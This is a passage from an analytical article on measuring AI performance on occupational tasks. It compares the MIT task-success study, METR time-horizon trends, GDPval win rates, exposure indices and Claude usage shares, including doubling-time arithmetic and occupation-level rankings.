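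The same equation also gives a doubling time, the time until new models can do tasks twice as long at the same success rate. Doubling the length lowers the log-odds by log₁₀(2) × 0.308, and the yearly gain of 0.411 has to make up for this:

doubling time = log₁₀(2) × |slope| ÷ yearly gain = 0.301 × 0.308 ÷ 0.411 = 0.226 years

The doubling time is 2.7 months. If the slope were 1.08 and the yearly gain the same, it would be 9.5 months. Success rates at the starting length would rise equally fast in both cases.

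As an extreme hypothetical case, suppose task length hardly matters (a slope of −0.02) and AI hardly improves (a yearly gain of 0.02). The doubling time is then 3.6 months, the same as METR's latest figure, but a success rate of 60% rises by only half a percentage point a year.

When a success curve is nearly flat, a small change in its height greatly changes the task length at which success drops to 50%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report how success rates change. The April version of their study put the 50% length at one week for models from the third quarter of 2025. The equation in the July version gives about 1,300 hours of work for August 2025, far longer than the tasks in the study. Yet the two versions give similar success rates on tasks of about three and a half hours, about 65% in April and 69% in July.

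For the same reason, MIT's doubling time of 2.7 months doesn't show that AI is improving faster at office work than at METR's software tasks. METR's original doubling time was much longer, at 207 days, but the formula converts it into a yearly gain of 0.57 with a slope of −1.08, or 1.06 with a slope of −2. Both gains are higher than MIT's 0.411.

### GDPval rose faster

On GDPval, the win-or-tie rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 39.0% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a gain of 1.5 in log-odds over 15 months, or 1.2 a year, about three times the pace in the MIT study. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the release dates in a table.

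GDPval scores then rose even faster. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% by December 2025, a gain over GPT-4o of about 2.8 in log-odds in 19 months, or 1.8 a year.

Part of this probably came from better handling of files, which the MIT study doesn't test, and better instructions or training may also have helped. The results of direct comparisons can also change quickly. If the AI's report is slightly worse than the professional's, a slight improvement may reverse the verdict, even though a manager would have accepted the AI's report before and after the change. The win-or-tie rate can therefore rise rapidly while the share of usable answers rises much less.

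### Projections for 2029 and 2030

The April version projected that AI would succeed at most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029 if progress continued at its recent pace. The July version projects 88% to 97% by 2030. Both ranges are for minimally sufficient quality. The July range is 85% to 96% for average quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality.

To reproduce a value from the middle of the main range, take a task of median length, 165 minutes, in January 2030. This is seven years after January 2023, and the logarithm of 165 is 2.22, so the log-odds are

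0.438 − 0.308 × 2.22 + 0.411 × 7 = 2.63

and the success rate is 93%.

The July projection is higher mainly because it extends a year further into the future. For January 2029, the July equation gives 85% for a 120-hour task and 93% for a six-minute task. Nearly all tasks in the study fall between these lengths, and both percentages are within the April range.

Mertens and colleagues call their projections an upper bound. They expect progress to slow because computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling and improvements in algorithms and chips may slow. But their equation continues the trend from 2024 and 2025, so actual success rates could also turn out higher than projected. The next table shows what the equation gives for the median task if the yearly gain changes after August 2025, when the newest models in the study came out.

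| Yearly gain after August 2025 | Success rate in January 2030 | Failures per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 85% | 15 |
| Unchanged | 93% | 7 |
| Twice as large | 99% | 1 |

AI does most of these tasks well in all three cases. The difference matters most to someone who has to find the failures.

The equation also assumes that success can approach 100%. Evaluators scored only AI answers, so nobody knows how often they would have accepted a colleague's work without edits. If they would have accepted it 90% of the time, for example because some people always find something to change, AI could match experienced workers and still never reach 93%.

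### Is progress speeding up or slowing down?

Progress doesn't appear to have slowed so far in 2026. METR's doubling time has fallen from seven months to less than four. On the Remote Labor Index, the best completion rate rose about sixfold in nine months, though some of that gain came from a better setup.

Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up in 2024, around when the first reasoning models came out. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. The MIT trend covers spring 2024 to summer 2025, so it already includes some of this acceleration. Extending the trend to 2030 therefore assumes that unusually fast progress will last, which supports the MIT team's caution.

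Ge and colleagues think METR's data are also compatible with a plateau. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Growth on such a curve speeds up until an inflection point and then slows toward a ceiling. They estimated that the inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. They acknowledge that this comparison is not strict, because the two methods minimize different kinds of error.

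They also explain how a series of slowdowns could look like steady exponential growth. In their model, a horizon is the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from training in reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Reasoning took off just as basic ability was leveling off. They estimate inflection points of November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning, after which only a new breakthrough could sustain the growth.

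METR objects that an S-curve is a poor choice while the data show no slowdown, because small changes in the data can then lead to very different ceilings. Later results support METR on the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours, would put the ceiling at about four hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, published 11 days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, was 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

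The version with two abilities is harder to reject because it puts the second inflection point in June 2026. METR's November figures show no sign of a slowdown since then, but five months is a short time. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile, not to make a forecast of their own. The same data can still fit very different futures.

It is less clear how much of the progress METR measured carries over to work that a program can't check. The November update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the newest models' test designs as "borderline above the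 bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

Data from inside AI companies also suggest that METR's horizons are too long for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. The slower growth is a stronger reason for doubt than the difference in level, because METR says that its tasks are tidier than real work, which could explain why its horizons are longer.

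The MIT assignments contain all the information needed, but a person has to judge the answers, so AI performance on them could have improved more slowly in 2026 than on METR's software tasks. If the MIT trend has continued, models released in November 2026 should succeed on about 79% of median-length assignments. MIT FutureTech could check this by having workers judge the newest models' answers to the same assignments.

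## Whether the measures rank occupations alike

How well AI does the tasks in a particular job, such as a lawyer's or a mechanic's, can differ from the average over all occupations, and the measures often disagree about it. Exposure estimates tend to put legal and computing jobs near the top, and coding is the most common use of Claude. But in the MIT study, AI did worst at legal tasks and did better at repair tasks than at computing tasks.

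### The measures side by side

The table below combines five sources. The success rates are from Mertens and colleagues, and those marked "April" are from the first version of their study. The exposure scores for language models are from *Comparing Theoretical and Observed AI Exposure* (Coverdale, 2026), which uses a variant of the ability-based index by Felten, Raj and Seamans in which the average occupation scores 0. The shares of Claude use are from Appel and colleagues and cover August 2025. Tomlinson and colleagues calculated the Copilot applicability scores from conversations in 2024, and the table gives the lowest and highest score among the occupation groups in each family. The GDPval information is from Transformer, which named some of the professions where AI did best in September 2025.

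| Job family | MIT success rate | Exposure score | Share of Claude use | Copilot score | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 1.43 | – | 0.06–0.17 | – |
| Life, physical and social science | 51.8% (April) | 0.73 | 7% | 0.13–0.26 | – |
| Management | 52.7% (April) | 0.96 | 3% | 0.11–0.18 | – |
| Arts, design and media | 55.2% (April) | – | – | 0.16–0.38 | Editors among the best |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 0.90 | 36% | 0.29–0.32 | Software developers among the best |
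| Business and financial | 56.7% (April) | 1.12 | 3% | 0.23–0.24 | – |
| Education and library | 60.4% (April) | – | 12% | 0.18–0.31 | – |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | – | – | 0.19–0.33 | – |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | – | – | 0.10–0.17 | Not covered |

A dash means these sources give no figure. Mertens and colleagues show each job family's share of tasks that passed their screen only in a chart, so the table leaves it out.

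Legal work has the highest exposure score and the lowest success rate in the MIT study. Computing accounts for 12 times as much Claude use as management, but its success rate is only about three points higher. The exposure ranking also depends on how occupations are weighted. Computing ranks sixth of 15 groups in Coverdale's table but third in the text, which gives more weight to occupations that employ more people.

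The Copilot scores also differ within legal work. Lawyers and judges score 0.17, but legal support workers, who include paralegals, score 0.06, the same as helpers on construction sites. Such a low score is hard to believe for a job that is largely reading and writing documents. Activities below the score's usage threshold count as zero, and specialized legal activities may fall below it just because few people ask a free chatbot about them.

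### How firm the MIT ranking is

Sampling error is typically larger for job families with fewer scored answers, and some have far fewer than others. It also depends on how often an evaluator gave the same verdict on all five answers to an assignment, because five verdicts that always match provide no more information than one, while independent verdicts each add information. The next table gives the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) for both extremes, calculated from the April sample sizes.

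| Job family | April rate | July rate | Assignments in April | Standard error, independent verdicts | Standard error, identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 46.8% | 49.8% | 50 | 3.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.9% | 55.6% | 391 | 1.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Office and administrative support | 63.2% | 63.9% | 373 | 1.1 points | 2.5 points |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 72.5% | 69.0% | 24 | 4.1 points | 9.1 points |

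The two small families moved most between versions, by about three points each, while the two large ones barely changed. Chance could easily produce shifts of that size.

The true standard errors are probably closer to the lower values. Mertens and colleagues report a standard error for the overall length slope that allows for several scores from the same person. We estimate that it is about 1.4 times what independent scores would give. If we apply the same factor to the July rate for legal work, which is based on about 120 assignments, its standard error is just under three points. The legal rate is 5.8 points below the rate for computing, a little less than two standard errors, so we can't be sure that AI does worse at legal tasks. Office work's lead of 8.3 points over computing is much more certain, at almost four standard errors.

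The broader pattern doesn't depend on any one small family. In April, the seven families with the lowest success rates were all professional desk work: law, science, management, engineering and architecture, arts and media, computing, and business. Their combined success rate was 54%, compared with 69% for six families of mostly manual work (repair, construction, transportation, production, cleaning and grounds maintenance, and farming). Even if each evaluator had given the same verdict every time, the 15-point gap would be about four standard errors. Grouping the families after seeing their results exaggerates the gap somewhat, but probably doesn't account for all of it.

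### Why repair scores higher than computing

The most important reason is that the MIT team tested different parts of these jobs. Suppose a mechanic replaces brakes, tracks down strange noises and writes estimates for customers. The screen excludes replacing brakes, and it may include tracking down noises only as a written list of things to check. Writing estimates passes easily, and language models are good at it. Most of a programmer's tasks pass the screen, including difficult ones like designing a large system. The 69.0% for repair is therefore an average over paperwork and written advice, while the 55.6% for computing comes much closer to covering the whole job.

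The assignments also differ in difficulty. Each one matches the occupation's usual education, so a legal assignment assumes a law degree and a repair assignment doesn't. If AI writes a good estimate for new brakes and a mediocre legal brief, it gets a higher score in repair, even if the brief is more impressive.

Task length can't explain much. The difference between 69.0% and 55.6% is 0.575 in log-odds. With the overall length slope of −0.27, computing assignments would have to take about 135 times as long as repair assignments to produce it:

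0.575 ÷ 0.27 = 2.13, and 10^2.13 ≈ 135.

For task length alone to explain the gap between repair and computing, a typical computing assignment would have to take more than three working weeks if a typical repair assignment took an hour. Length probably explains even less than the overall slope suggests, because part of that slope comes from differences between occupations. When Mertens and colleagues compared only tasks within the same occupation, the slope flattened from −0.24 to −0.17.

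Strict evaluators are a more serious possibility, because a small difference in standards could explain the low rate for legal work. Across all occupations, 60.0% of answers scored at least 7 and 49.7% scored at least 8. If lawyers scored every answer one point lower than other evaluators would, the share of legal answers scoring at least 7 could fall to the actual 49.8% even if AI were no worse at legal work. Lawyers may well be stricter, since they are trained to look for weaknesses in a document and an error can make a client lose a case. The team could test this by mixing human-written answers in with the AI answers. If lawyers also rejected half of their colleagues' work, the low rate would be weak evidence that AI is worse at legal work.

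The text-only format may also lower results for computing tasks more than for other work. A programmer normally runs the code, reads the error message and fixes the problem, but the models in the MIT study couldn't do any of this. Lacking tools matters much less when a model writes a hotel clerk's reply to a guest.

### GDPval results by occupation

GDPval is less sensitive to strict evaluators because its graders compare the AI's work with a professional's, so a grader who dislikes everything doesn't lower the AI's score. Software development was among the professions where AI did best in GDPval, which is consistent with strict evaluators or the lack of tools having lowered computing's scores in the MIT study. But GDPval can't separate these explanations, because its models also had tools.

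Patwardhan and colleagues found that some occupations had low win rates for every model, while in others several models were close to the professionals. These results are very uncertain because each occupation has only five tasks in the gold subset. With nine verdicts per task, a 50% win rate in an occupation has a standard error of 7 points if all verdicts are independent and 22 points if the verdicts on each task always agree. A difference of 20 points between lawyers and accountants could easily be chance.

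The sectors have more tasks, but they don't correspond to job families. The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale. OpenAI's government sector consists of recreation workers, compliance officers, police supervisors, administrative services managers and social workers. O*NET puts each of these occupations in a different job family, so we can't tell which MIT rate to compare with the good result for government.

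An occupation's rank in GDPval also depends on the kind of file its workers produce. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, compared with 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. GPT-5's win rate on plain text was 22%. All the MIT answers were plain text, and 60.0% of them passed, so an occupation that mostly delivers plain text could rank low in GDPval and high in the MIT study.

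### Multiplying the addressable share by the success rate

The exposure and MIT rankings partly conflict because only exposure counts every task in a job. Multiplying the share of tasks that passed the MIT screen by the success rate puts the removed tasks back in:

62.6% × 60.0% ≈ 38%.

If the unscored tasks are like those in the sample, this corresponds to about 7,060 of O*NET's 18,786 tasks. Under stricter standards, the result is 31% for answers of at least average quality and 17% for superior ones.

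The same calculation for a job family needs the share of its tasks that AI can address. Anthropic reports two such shares based on the 2023 exposure ratings, 94% for computing and 90% for office and administrative work. These ratings require a larger time saving than the MIT screen but allow for added software, so the results are only a rough guide:

- Computing: 94% × 55.6% ≈ 52%
- Office and administrative support: 90% × 63.9% ≈ 58%

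The choice of screen can't change these results much. Even if every computing task were addressable, the product for computing would be only 55.6%, and office work would still rank higher as long as at least about 82% of its tasks were addressable.

Repair probably drops far below both. To match computing's 52%, about 76% of repair tasks would have to be addressable. That is well above the 62.6% average for all occupations and implausible for a family in which most of the work is done by hand. So the apparent reversal between repair and computing mostly disappears once we count the tasks that the screen removed. Legal work, however, stays behind computing unless its measured success rate is too low, because its product can't exceed 49.8% even if every legal task passed the screen.

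The 38% counts a whole task even if AI did only the written part of it, so it is not the share of work that AI can automate. Suppose eight of a mechanic's 20 tasks pass the screen, and AI succeeds at the written part 69% of the time. That gives 40% × 69% ≈ 28% of the mechanic's tasks. But if writing takes up only 10% of the mechanic's day, the usable answers cover about 7% of the day.

Like the success rate, the product leaves out the work of checking the answers and collecting the information that the MIT assignments provide.

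### How closely exposure and usage agree

Researchers have compared exposure with usage in much more detail than they have compared either one with performance tests. In *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*, Adhikari (2026) matched exposure measures compiled by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, with data on Claude use for 586 occupations.

The analysis uses two kinds of correlation, which give quite different results. The Pearson correlation measures how close the values come to a straight line, while the Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. For example, suppose five occupations have exposure scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and account for 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 90% of AI use. The two rankings are identical, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only 0.73 because the share of AI use jumps from 4% to 90% at the last occupation instead of rising in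 a straight line.

| Measure compared with Claude use | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Composite of six measures | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 2023 exposure ratings by people | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2023 exposure ratings by GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Ability-based index by Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Microsoft's Copilot applicability score | 0.49 | 0.26 |

The exposure measures are therefore a fair guide to which occupations use Claude more, but a poor one to how much more. None explains more than about 13% of the variation in use. Programmers and software developers account for over 13% of Claude use, and the most exposed tenth of occupations accounts for about 45%.

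Adhikari left out occupations that had no match in the Claude data, and these had much lower exposure on average. If most of them are missing because hardly anyone uses Claude for their tasks, including them would probably have raised the rank correlations.

The Copilot score has the lowest rank correlation with Claude use, although both come from records of real conversations. This makes sense because Microsoft designed the score to ignore how popular an activity is once it passes the threshold. The score agrees much better with the 2023 exposure ratings. Tomlinson and colleagues found an employment-weighted correlation of 0.73 between the two.

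Results for proofreaders depend heavily on the method. By Microsoft's measure, the 2023 ratings underestimated how useful AI is for them, but by Adhikari's, proofreaders use Claude much less than their exposure predicts. If a student wants an essay corrected, Microsoft counts the request toward an editing activity that proofreaders share with many other occupations, while Anthropic may assign it to another occupation's task. Proofreading is also a small occupation, and a share of total use doesn't adjust for the number of workers.

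Adhikari found that payroll clerks, data entry keyers and legal secretaries also use Claude less than expected, and suggests that rigid software and compliance rules hold them back. That may be true, but the data don't rule out other explanations. For example, these workers may use AI built into their payroll or document software, which Claude's records don't include.

Coverdale found a similar gap for law in the UK. Legal occupations ranked first of 15 groups on exposure but only ninth or eleventh on Claude use relative to employment (the text and the table differ). Computing ranked first on use, with 5.5% of jobs and about 27% of Claude conversations. Coverdale points out that UK law firms mostly buy Microsoft Copilot, so Claude data may greatly understate lawyers' use of AI. The rank correlation between exposure and relative use was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.75,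 so there may be no relationship. The correlation rises to 0.59 without farming, which has too few Claude conversations for a reliable figure.

The exposure estimates also differ from one another. Yin and colleagues got rankings of at-risk jobs from different AI models, and those rankings barely correlated, according to Northwestern University. The composite measure may have had the highest rank correlation with Claude use because averaging several measures cancels out some of their individual errors.

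Exposure and usage measures may agree largely because desk work is easy to distinguish from physical work. For example, programmers score higher than roofers on both. The MIT study had already removed most physical tasks, so its ranking depends on differences within written work, where the other measures are least reliable. A low correlation between MIT success rates and exposure scores would therefore not show that either is wrong.

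The measures also relate differently to pay. Tomlinson and colleagues found almost no relationship between an occupation's Copilot score and its wage, with a correlation of 0.13. Anthropic found that workers in the quarter with the highest observed exposure earned 47% more than workers with none. Part of this difference arises because Anthropic compared only these two groups, leaving out everyone in between. The many programmers who use Claude may explain some of the rest.

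Anthropic also compared its measure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections for 2024 to 2034. For every ten-point increase in observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. The 2023 exposure ratings alone showed no such relationship. This is weak evidence that usage data improve on exposure ratings, because the relationship is slight and the projections are forecasts rather than measured job growth.
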